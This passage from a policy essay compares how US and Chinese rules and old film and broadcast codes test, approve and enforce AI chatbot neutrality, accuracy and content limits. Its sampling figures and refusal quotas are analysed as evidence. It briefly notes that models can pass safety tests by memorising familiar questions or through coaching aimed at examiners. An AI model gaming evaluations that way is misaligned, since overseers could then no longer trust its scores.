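There is a good case for a rule of this kind. It would let companies sell openly progressive or openly conservative chatbots, which a duty of neutrality would not allow. Users can't inspect a model's training, so they depend on what the developer tells them. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes the draft overall but calls the underlying concern genuine and agrees that a good motive doesn't excuse deception. *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that there is agreement across the political spectrum that people misunderstand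 how generative AI works and that developers' own statements have contributed.

The logic also applies outside American politics. If a company trained a chatbot to give the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen and then advertised it to Americans as accurate, all five steps would apply.

### The objections

The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that there is no undistorted model for a developer to return to. A pretrained model needs post-training to be useful, and post-training always involves choices about what a good answer is. They write that single facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that it makes no sense to call a model's behaviour as a whole accurate or inaccurate.

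This argument is persuasive for advice on a marriage or a judgement on a contested war. It is less persuasive when a developer trains a model to give a false date for a battle, because a reader can check the date without knowing what an undistorted model would look like. Sayyed's proposal fits this difference well, since he would limit the theory to things the FTC can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a constraint the company had promised.

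The second step of the FTC's argument, about what customers believe, has little evidence. Sayyed points out that under the agency's own 1983 policy, it often needs surveys or similar evidence to show that customers read an implied promise into an advertisement. He regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, boasts that nobody takes literally. The 90 percent figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they assume about the training. The draft's evidence that companies are secretly distorting facts consists of one news report about an employee's remarks. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, adds that customers may just as reasonably expect an AI tool to obey anti-discrimination law. The FTC could answer much of this criticism by commissioning surveys, and its theory would be much stronger if they supported its assumption.

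Sayyed also objects that the draft's examples all run in one political direction, towards "equity" and against disparate impact (a practice's unequal effect on different groups), while the draft exempts refusals of legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. An unexpected safety refusal also sets aside a user's request for an aim she didn't choose. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks Anthropic's recent re-release of its model Fable 5 could count as steering because safety filters send some questions to less capable models. The cybersecurity exemption might cover some of this rerouting, but the draft offers no principle for deciding which hidden aims are acceptable.

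The constitutional objection is that a developer makes editorial choices when it decides what its model will say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' decisions about which posts to show as protected expression, and said the government may not adjust private speech to achieve a better balance of views. The ACLU and the three digital-rights groups rely on the case. The digital-rights groups ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed political aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. Cato asks whether the FTC could have prosecuted Fox News over its old slogan, "Fair & Balanced".

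Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. A company would then have a weak defence if it lied when it advertised "no political training of any kind", but a strong one if it had promised to be "helpful" and an official found its answers on immigration slanted. The Court in *Moody* also left open whether its reasoning covers the output of language models.

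The critics disagree about state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI laws, most of them in the states, in its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), and wants Congress to replace the patchwork. Cato considers Colorado's law itself a restriction on speech. The ACLU defends such laws, arguing that hiring and lending are conduct, which a state may regulate whether a person or a program makes the decision. But all three reject what R Street calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

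Sayyed uses the draft itself to argue against overriding state law. If disclosure cures deception, a developer can obey both governments by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling its customers. The FTC might respond that a law like Colorado's obstructs federal policy by making hidden adjustments more likely, but no court has ruled on the theory.

*Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation, lists the close of comments on 31 July 2026 as its last event. No final version of the statement appears to have followed.

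### How developers measure neutrality

Developers mostly test for equal treatment, because they can do it without first agreeing on the right answer. A tester takes one request and writes its mirror image:

- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that Congress should raise the minimum wage."
- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that Congress should not raise the minimum wage."

Suppose the model answers the first with 600 confident words and four pieces of evidence, and the second with 350 words, one piece of evidence and a closing paragraph on the other side's best points. Either essay might look acceptable alone, but comparing them shows that the model helps one user more than the other.

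Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the answers in each pair for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help, and the score is the percentage of pairs it judged even-handed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it designed the test and used its own model to grade it, though two competitors' models scored higher than its own.

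Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, which is closer to a measure of balance. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, although the two models scored almost the same on equal treatment. An agency that asked only for a "neutral" model would not have specified which result it cared about.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than the company's earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly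 worded conservative ones.

It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That number is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 were political, a rate of 0.01 percent overall would mean bias in 2 percent of the political ones.

Both companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the scores only describe models from late 2025. Each test was built around American politics. An even-handedness score of 95 doesn't show whether the other 5 percent of pairs all lean the same way. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model could get full marks for two equally misleading essays about the minimum wage. A model that said Biden won the 2020 election in one answer and Trump won in the other, with equal confidence, would do better on a paired test than one that gave the correct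 result both times. Testers can leave such topics out, but then they have to judge which questions are open.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test could certify a model as fully neutral. People disagree about what neutrality is, and bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way users interact with a model. Hiring more representative human raters would not remove this bias. The digital-rights groups quote a 2026 article in which David Rozado and Philip Tetlock write that such raters still pass on their society's prevailing assumptions.

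Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to do so, some for a single answer, some for a whole system and one for the market. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views or be open about its slant. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing avoids taking a side but leaves the user without an answer, and presenting several reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

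One proposed approach for the market is to have many models with different leanings, so that no single model has to be neutral. The FTC's disclosure rule could help with that if users knew which leaning they were choosing. It would do little for people who have to use a federal agency's chatbot, but the agency could at least specify in its contract which kind of neutrality it wants, on which topics, and what score would be good enough.

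## Enforcement before and after release

Once an agency has set a passing score, someone has to test the model and decide what happens if it fails. Officials can do this before release, or wait until the model gives an objectionable answer and then punish the company.

The timing of enforcement changes who has to act. A censor who reviews films before release can block one by doing nothing, because the distributor has to wait for approval. A regulator who acts after release has to bring a case, and by then the public has seen the material and can judge whether the complaint makes sense.

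American courts distrust advance review partly for this reason. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Justice William Brennan thought limits on film censors were necessary "because the censor's business is to censor". The Court ruled that a censor must quickly either grant a licence or go to court, and must prove there that the law does not protect the film.

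Advance review lets a company learn about a problem while it is still cheap to fix, and it can stop seriously harmful material before it reaches anyone. But an examiner can read only a sample of a language model's answers before approving the model, which may produce millions more afterwards.

### One film in Joseph Breen's office

From 1934 the Hollywood studios' association enforced the Production Code through an office run by Joseph Breen. In 1942 Warner Bros. sent the office the script of *Casablanca* in instalments because the writers hadn't finished it.

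The film is about refugees who need exit visas to escape Morocco. In the draft, the police chief, Captain Renault, gave visas to women who slept with him, and the married heroine, Ilsa, resumed an affair with Rick, a bar owner. Breen's office told the studio that it could not approve the suggestion that Renault habitually seduced women who needed visas. It was also worried about a night scene in Rick's apartment, and advised the studio to change the transition after the couple's embrace and keep any bed or couch out of the next shot.

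Warner Bros. changed the dialogue and staging but kept the story. In the finished film, a young wife asks Rick whether Renault keeps his word, and an adult viewer can guess what Renault has asked of her. After the embrace in the apartment, the film cuts to the airport's searchlight and then back to Rick, standing at the window with a cigarette. The office accepted these hints, although it had objected to plainer versions of the same events.

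Breen's staff also watched completed films. If they approved one, they issued a numbered certificate, and the studio could show the association's seal on screen. A studio that disagreed with Breen could appeal to the association's directors in New York, most of whom ran film companies.

A member that released a film without the seal faced a $25,000 fine. *Casablanca* cost about $1 million to make, so the fine would have added about 2.5 percent to its cost, and a studio with a likely hit could have afforded that. Losing the cinemas would have hurt much more. The studios had agreed not to show films without a seal. According to *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the five largest studios had interests in only about 17 percent of American cinemas, but these included at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in the big cities. An unapproved film therefore could not open in most of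 the places where films made their money.

The association could also punish a producer after release. It had approved Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw*, but in 1946 it withdrew the seal because his advertisements emphasised the actress Jane Russell's breasts. A federal judge refused to stop the association. Hughes kept showing the film in cinemas willing to run it without the seal, and it made a lot of money. The system worked well against studios that depended on one another's cinemas, but poorly against a rich producer who enjoyed the publicity.

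### Broadcasters' seals and licences

Television stations that subscribed to the NAB's code could display a Seal of Good Practice. A review board could take the seal away, but the NAB had no equivalent of keeping a film out of cinemas. The seal probably influenced few viewers' choice of channel. In 1959 the board acted against stations that showed commercials for Preparation H, a haemorrhoid treatment. Some lost the seal and others left the code, but they all stayed on the air.

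The networks did most of the review before broadcast themselves, through "standards and practices" departments that read scripts and asked for cuts. These departments had much more power over producers than the seal gave the NAB over stations, because a network could refuse to show a programme its own staff disliked.

Federal law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, so it normally acts on complaints after a programme has aired. It can fine the station or refuse to renew its licence. Until 1981 licences lasted only three years, so the FCC could often review a station's record.

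The FCC was reluctant to use this power. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, asked it not to renew the licence of WLBT, a local television station that had kept supporters of civil rights off the air. The FCC refused them a hearing and renewed the licence for a year. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that viewers were entitled to take part in the renewal proceedings. The FCC then held a hearing and renewed the licence again. In 1969 the court overturned that decision too, and the owner eventually lost the station.

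A complaint could harm a station even without a ruling, because the FCC could delay the station's licence renewal while the complaint was pending. By 2011 more than a million indecency complaints were waiting for a decision. Complaints were also a poor guide to public opinion. In 2004 the trade magazine *Mediaweek* reported an FCC estimate that one campaign group, the Parents Television Council, had filed 99.8 percent of the previous year's indecency complaints.

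### The Chinese standard's numerical tests

GB/T 45654-2025 sets numerical limits for both the training data and the finished model. CSET's translation gives these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
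| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
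| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A data source can be a web domain, a commercial supplier or an open dataset. Suppose a provider samples 1,000 pages from a foreign newspaper's website and finds 60 that break the rules. That is 6 percent, which is over the 5 percent limit, so the provider has to give up the whole site, including the pages that break no rules. A huge encyclopaedia could contain many more forbidden pages and still pass, because they would make up a smaller share of the total. The provider would then only have to filter those pages out. The limit is therefore hardest on small sources that specialise in politics.

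The checks after filtering allow for mistakes. A collection of a billion documents could include 20 million unacceptable ones and still meet the 98 percent mark. A provider can't assume that a model trained on approved data will give approved answers, which helps explain why the standard also requires tests of the answers.

The provider's library of at least 10,000 keywords must include 200 for each of the eight risks listed under "socialist core values" and 100 for each of the nine types of discrimination. These quotas add up to only 2,500 keywords, so the provider has a lot of freedom in choosing the rest.

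To test the model's unfiltered answers, the provider assembles at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates them at least monthly.

The 90 percent pass mark applies to the average score across very different subjects. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the core-values and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. The three most political items (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism) could therefore account for as few as 150 of the 2,000 questions. A model that failed all 150 and passed everything else would score 92.5 percent. The standard sets no separate pass mark for political questions, though officials would surely notice such a result.

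Two more question banks test what the model refuses. It must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions sampled from the bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 sampled from the bank it should answer. The second bank includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a model can't pass simply by refusing to discuss those subjects.

A model could still refuse a whole topic and pass, though. If the must-answer bank had 500 questions, with the minimum 20 on the political system and 20 on history, a model that refused only the history questions would be refusing 4 percent of the bank and would usually pass if it answered everything else. A model that refused both sets would be refusing 8 percent and would almost certainly fail. The test also measures only refusals, so an answer about a historical event that leaves out the central fact still counts as answered.

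The rule can require a specialised chatbot to refuse questions that a general chatbot would have to answer. A company that makes a medical model may leave unrelated subjects out of the must-answer bank, but it then has to include them in the must-refuse bank. Its chatbot may therefore have to refuse a question about Chinese history.

### How much a sample of 1,000 reveals

A random sample can give a misleading result by luck. Suppose a model would give acceptable answers to 88 percent of all the questions that a fair test might include. It should fail, since the pass mark is 90 percent. In a random test of 1,000 questions it will pass 880 on average, but the number will vary from one test to another. The standard deviation, which measures how much results typically vary, is

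√(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3 questions

A model that averages 880 acceptable answers will reach 900 only about 3 percent of the time, because 900 is almost two standard deviations above its average. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 92 percent has about a 1 percent chance of failing, and one at exactly 90 percent passes about half the time.

A smaller test would be much less reliable. With 100 questions, the 88 percent model would pass about a third of the time.

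These figures are for a single test. If the company could draw ten fresh samples and report only the best result, the 88 percent model would have roughly a one in four chance of passing at least once. The standard makes this harder by requiring the model to pass two checks, one by people and one by software.

### Who writes the questions

Drawing questions at random does not fix a question bank that is too easy. Almost any model will refuse to explain how to overthrow the government. Asking why students occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989 is a harder test, because the model has to recognise a sensitive subject in an ordinary question.

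Suppose a model responds acceptably to 97 percent of blunt questions but only 70 percent of subtle ones. If nine-tenths of the question bank is blunt, the model scores 94.3 percent and will almost certainly pass. Its score falls to 83.5 percent if half the bank is subtle, and it will almost certainly fail. A company that writes its own questions can therefore affect the result far more than luck can, and it may do so without meaning to cheat if its staff think of the obvious questions first.

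The company also writes the criteria for an acceptable answer. The standard suggests that the company build a bank of risky questions, use them to improve the model and then test again, but it does not clearly require the company to keep those questions out of the final test. A good score may therefore show only that the model has memorised answers to familiar questions.

The measurement of needless refusals has the same problem. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, notes that the questions used to measure them are not public and that companies most likely write them. A model can then stay within the 5 percent limit while refusing many harmless questions on subjects close to the sensitive ones. For example, the standard requires questions about China's history but not about protests in Estonia.

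Companies can pay specialised agencies to prepare them for the test, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Woo. These agencies can make a model safer by finding real weaknesses, but they also have a commercial incentive to focus on what the examiners are likely to ask.

Officials may demand much more than the published minimum. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The figures date from before the national standard took effect, so they may not describe current practice.

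### Registration and the authorities' own tests

The Chinese authorities don't have to accept a company's own results. The most detailed account of how they check them comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had guided AI companies through registration. They described a procedure with these main steps:

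1. The company first files details of its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. For a chatbot open to the public, it then submits a safety self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It creates accounts through which the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can test the model before release.
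4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once they are satisfied, the company can release the model and the CAC adds it to a public list.

Some of the lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside organisations. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or only forwarded documents. *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* describes local offices sending filings to the central CAC for approval, which suggests that a provincial official's consent is not enough.

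The official tests reduce the problem of companies writing easy questions, because companies have not seen the examiners' questions. But those questions and the score the examiners require are not public. A company can meet every numerical requirement in the standard and still have to retrain its model because an official disliked an answer.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese regulation, cites lawyers who have observed that many companies now only have to file their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' descriptions support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since a company would be unlikely to retrain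 its model several times just to file an assessment. But the evidence is two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure was constantly changing.

An application that uses an already registered model goes through a lighter local procedure. Zhang's description seems more accurate for this procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 fully registered services and 955 such applications by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Each application must prominently display the name and registration number of the model it uses.

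This growth shows that companies can get through registration, but not how many gave up, since the government publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. But this also means that an unsuccessful company may never receive a final decision that it could challenge. The rule in *Freedman* would not have allowed Maryland's film censors to keep a distributor waiting in this way.

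### Punishment after release in China

Approval does not protect a Chinese provider from later punishment. In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against AI abuses, including disinformation and harm to children. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists model registration and safety review among the things officials would examine.

In *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), Xinhua reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products in the first stage of a campaign against abuses in AI applications. They also removed over six million pieces of content and penalised 26,000 accounts. The targets included missing registrations, weak filters, unlabelled AI images and attempts to poison training data. The totals aren't broken down by offence, so they don't show how many companies faced action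 over political answers.

During the campaign, the phone maker Huawei added a registration check to its app store. App stores can have much the same effect as the cinemas that Hollywood studios controlled, because a chatbot that is kept out of them loses many potential users even if no one fines its maker.

Companies must also repeat their internal safety assessment after any important model update and employ people to monitor the service. For models that run on a phone, the standard requires a keyword check on the device and a log of safety events that the phone can upload or export. Three of the services registered in September and October 2026 used such models.

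Providers must also announce a rule that temporarily suspends users who repeatedly enter illegal content. Hollywood's code applied only to the people who made and showed films, but a chatbot's user helps produce the answer. Under the provider's rule, a student who keeps rewording a question about 1989 to get past a refusal might lose access, although the standard allows each provider to decide how many attempts lead to suspension.

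### American contract remedies

American agencies have no equivalent of the 90 percent mark. Under the Unbiased AI Principles, an agency relies on documents from the vendor before it buys a model and on complaints from its own staff afterwards. OMB requires agencies to request at least four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The summary may include test scores, but OMB does not set a minimum score.

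The Energy Department put these instructions into practice in May 2026, with an acquisition letter on implementing OMB's memorandum. It works as follows:

1. Before inviting bids, the office that wants an AI system assesses the system's likely impact, including what tests for bias it needs.
2. The invitation states minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, and asks bidders how they will test for bias and reduce it.
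3. The winning contractor tests the model for political and other bias, normally checks again each year, and gives notice before making changes that are likely to affect accuracy or neutrality.
4. Users report biased or inaccurate answers, and the contractor has to deal with the reports.
5. If the department finds a material failure, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for the contractor to correct the problem at its own expense.
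6. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend features, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract.

The department leaves the accuracy threshold to be set for each purchase and does not ask for a numerical threshold for bias. A vendor whose model treats 94 percent of mirrored political requests alike could not tell from the letter whether that was enough.

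The department's contract clause defines neutrality more clearly. By default, the model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", though a user can ask for a particular perspective. Testers can check this with paired questions more easily than they can check for "ideological dogmas". Because of the word "systematically", one slanted answer should not count as a violation.

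The clause is less clear about who would write the paired questions. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean almost any division of the work. If vendors supply the questions, the results will have the same weakness as a Chinese company's self-assessment. If the department writes them, its officials' political assumptions may affect the score. A question bank that both sides could inspect and criticise would reduce both problems, though a vendor could then train its model on the questions.

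For now, the letter exempts the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories, because officials had not worked out how to apply the rules to research. These are some of the department's biggest contracts.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a bad way to measure how common a problem is. Suppose staff ask a model 100,000 questions in a month, 1 percent of the answers are slanted, and users report one slanted answer in 200. The department will receive five reports. It would also receive five if only 0.1 percent of answers were slanted but users reported one in 20. A random test could easily distinguish these two models. Reports can also come mainly from people with a cause, as indecency complaints to the FCC did.

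Termination for default is more serious for the contractor than an ordinary cancellation. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, but it must pay for the work already done and some of the contractor's other costs. After a default, the contractor may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Executive Order 14319 also makes the vendor pay to remove a model that fails to comply.

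OMB tells agencies to make the requirements "material" to payment, so a vendor that knowingly gives false assurances about them may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages. A company that promised "reasonable" testing and did it has a good defence, and is in a much stronger position than one that promised a neutral model without testing it.

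American vendors have better protection against a mistaken official than Chinese providers do, because a contractor can challenge a termination before a contract appeals board or in court. But without a pass mark, the official has more room to decide what counts as a failure, and a small vendor may change its model rather than spend years on an appeal.

Little is known so far about how strictly agencies will use these powers. The best-known federal action against an AI vendor, the order to stop using Anthropic's technology, arose from a dispute about military uses of its model rather than from the Unbiased AI Principles. Under contracts that adopted the Energy Department's clause in May 2026, the first annual check would normally fall in 2027. Warnings to contractors and poor performance ratings are usually confidential, so an agency could make a vendor retrain its model without the public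 finding out.

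## How codes change after they are adopted

A vendor that retrains its model after a confidential warning changes the answers people get, even though its contract reads as it did before. This is one form of drift, meaning a change in what a code requires or produces after its adoption, whether or not its text changes. Drift can happen in three ways:

- Amendment: the authors rewrite the text.
- Reinterpretation: the text stays the same, but the people who apply it read it differently.
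- Product drift: the text and its reading both stay the same, but the product starts to behave differently.

Hollywood's Production Code office judged two of the director Otto Preminger's films twice each, and the films illustrate amendment and reinterpretation. In 1955 the office refused a seal to *The Man with the Golden Arm*, in which Frank Sinatra plays a heroin addict, because the Code barred films about drug addiction. The studios amended the Code in 1956 to relax that ban, and the film received its seal in 1961.

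The office had also refused a seal to Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* in 1953, mainly because it treated seduction and virginity too lightly. The 1956 text still ruled out seduction as a subject for comedy, yet this film also got a seal in 1961. The examiners had begun to read the clause more generously. The FCC also changed how it read its indecency rule in 2004, though it became stricter.

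Product drift is easiest to find in language models, because retraining a model for one purpose can alter its answers on other subjects. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2 percent to 8 percent. A stricter reading of OpenAI's rules could explain GPT-4's drop but hardly GPT-3.5's rise as well, so at least one of the changes was probably a side effect of retraining.

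An outsider can detect an amendment by comparing dated copies of the text, if the authors publish them. Reinterpretation shows up when officials decide the same case differently, as they did with *The Moon Is Blue*. Regulators rarely publish decisions about a model's answers, so a tester has to put a fixed set of questions to successive versions of several companies' models. If most models under one code change their answers in the same direction within a few weeks, the regulator has probably changed its reading. If only one model's answers change, just after an update, the update is the more likely cause. Either inference could be wrong, because companies train on one another's outputs and an official may have complained to just one of them. Old and new copies of the annotators' guidelines would be much better evidence.

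### The decline of the Production Code

*The Moon Is Blue* is a mild comedy about a young woman who talks frankly about sex and remains a virgin. United Artists, which was not one of the five studios that owned the big cinema chains, released it without a seal. Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned it, but large chains elsewhere booked it, and it earned United Artists about $3.5 million. In 1955 the Supreme Court overturned the Kansas ban.

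After *The Man with the Golden Arm* also succeeded without a seal, the studios rewrote the Code in December 1956. They allowed films to deal with drug addiction, prostitution and kidnapping under certain conditions, and dropped the ban on sexual relationships between black and white people. They kept the ban on what the Code called "sex perversion", which mainly meant homosexuality, until 1961.

In the 1960s the association began to grant exceptions. *The Pawnbroker*, a film about a Holocaust survivor in New York, briefly showed bare breasts in a scene that reminds him of his wife in a concentration camp. The Code forbade nudity, so the office refused a seal. In 1965 the appeals board voted six to three to approve the film as a "special and unique case", on condition that the producer shortened the scenes with nudity. The board did not change the nudity clause, but producers of other serious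 films could now ask for the same exception.

In 1966 Warner Bros. asked the association for an exception to allow the swearing in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* The association agreed after the studio changed a little of the dialogue and promised that cinemas would not admit anyone under 18 without a parent. That September it replaced the old Code with a short set of general standards and a label for films that it "suggested for mature audiences". In November 1968 it introduced four age ratings: G, M, R and X. The association had moved from controlling the content of films to controlling who could see them, and the age limit on *Virginia Woolf* was an early example.

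Historians usually give four explanations for the Code's decline: the studios' loss of their cinemas, competition from television, court rulings, and changing public taste.

The loss of the cinemas best explains why the seal stopped working. After the Supreme Court's 1948 decision in the *Paramount* antitrust case, the five largest studios had to sell their cinema chains, and the new owners had less reason to turn away a profitable film without a seal. But the Code lasted another 20 years, and most studios went on submitting their films. The sales explain how it became possible to defy the Code, but not why anyone would want to.

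Television gave film producers a motive to offer something that viewers couldn't get free at home, where the NAB's code kept programmes fairly tame. Americans went to the cinema about 90 million times a week in 1946 and roughly half as often by the mid-1950s. Television can't explain the whole fall, because attendance had already dropped by about a third by 1950, when only about one American household in eleven had a set.

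The studios had justified censoring themselves as a way to avoid state censorship. The courts weakened that threat in 1952, when *Burstyn* brought films under the First Amendment, and again in 1965 with *Freedman*. Court rulings also help explain why age ratings arrived in 1968. That April, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Supreme Court let states forbid the sale to minors of sexual material that adults could lawfully buy. The same day, in *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, it struck down a city's film-classification law for vague wording, which suggested that a clearer law might survive. The industry had its own ratings in place within seven months.

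Public taste is harder to assess because much of the evidence is box-office success, which also depended on cinemas' willingness to show the films. Better evidence comes from the ratings of the Catholic organisation whose threatened boycott had helped bring about strict enforcement in 1934. It condemned *The Pawnbroker*, but a year later classified *Virginia Woolf* as acceptable for adults, with reservations.

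Of the four, the loss of the cinemas probably mattered most. Films that broke the Code could have made money in the 1930s too, but few could reach the best cinemas. Chinese registration is less likely to collapse in this way, because it rests on the state's legal powers rather than on an agreement among companies that own the outlets.

### The end of the broadcasters' codes

The NAB's television code ended much more abruptly, and over advertising rather than sex or politics. In 1979 the Justice Department sued over the code's limits on advertising minutes per hour, on the number of commercials and interruptions, and on advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute.

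In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), Judge Harold Greene held the two-product rule illegal without a trial. Under the rule, a company that could advertise soap and toothpaste in 15 seconds each could not put both in one 30-second commercial, so it had to buy more time than it needed. Greene found that this artificially raised demand for airtime. He left the other two limits for trial.

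The NAB suspended its advertising rules and later that year settled the case by agreeing to drop them. In early 1983 it abolished the rest of the code, including programme standards that the government had not challenged. The association presumably saw little benefit in defending them after years of litigation over the family viewing hour.

Much of the behaviour a code requires can continue after the code ends. When the 30-year-old television code ended, the networks' own standards departments continued to review scripts, so viewers would have noticed limited change. Distillers also kept spirits advertisements off television until 1996 under a separate voluntary ban.

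### Four versions of China's requirements

China's standard for generative AI went through three earlier versions in which the pass marks hardly changed. The national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in 2023. It published a final technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. In May 2024 the authorities issued a draft national standard, which CSET has also translated. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

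| Requirement | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Blacklist it | Don't use it; check before and after collection | Same | Same |
| Training data, checked by people | 96% of 4,000 items acceptable | Same | Same | Same, but 4,000 items of each type |
| Training data, checked by software | 98% of a 10% sample acceptable | Same | Same | Same, for each type |
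| Model answers | 90% acceptable in each of three checks | Same | Same | 90% in each of two checks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 95% refused | Same | Same | Same |
| Questions the model must answer | At most 5% refused | Same | Same | Same |
| Keyword library | 10,000 words, no update schedule | Weekly updates | Same | Same |
| Main question bank | 2,000 questions, no update schedule | Monthly updates | Same | Same |
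| Suspension of users | No rule | After three illegal inputs in a row or five in a day | After a number the provider sets | Same |
| List of 31 risks | Binding | Binding | For reference | For reference |

The earlier versions required three separate checks of the model's answers, by people, by keywords and by a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). The 2025 standard combines the two automated checks, which makes the test slightly easier. If the checks were independent, a model with an even chance of passing each one would pass all three about one time in eight, and both of the new ones about one time in four.

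Making the risk list "for reference" was a smaller concession than it looks, because the final standard has a binding 90 percent threshold defined by the same 31 risks. The May 2024 draft had moved that threshold into a reference appendix too, but the final standard made it binding again. The refusal rates stayed in the appendix.

The May 2024 version dropped several political requirements, and the 2025 standard did not restore them. Both earlier versions required providers to steer models towards "positive" content and forbade training on information that the authorities block under cybersecurity law. Under the wording of the 2025 standard alone, a provider could train on a blocked foreign website if no more than 5 percent of its content broke the rules, though other laws may still prevent this.

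A requirement deleted from a standard can survive elsewhere. The first two versions allowed providers to build only on foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) that the authorities had registered. The 2025 standard dropped this clause, but the public registry still requires an application to display the registration number of the model it uses. Comparing only the standards would therefore give the false impression that the government no longer cared which model a company used.

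### How weekly and monthly updates move the rule

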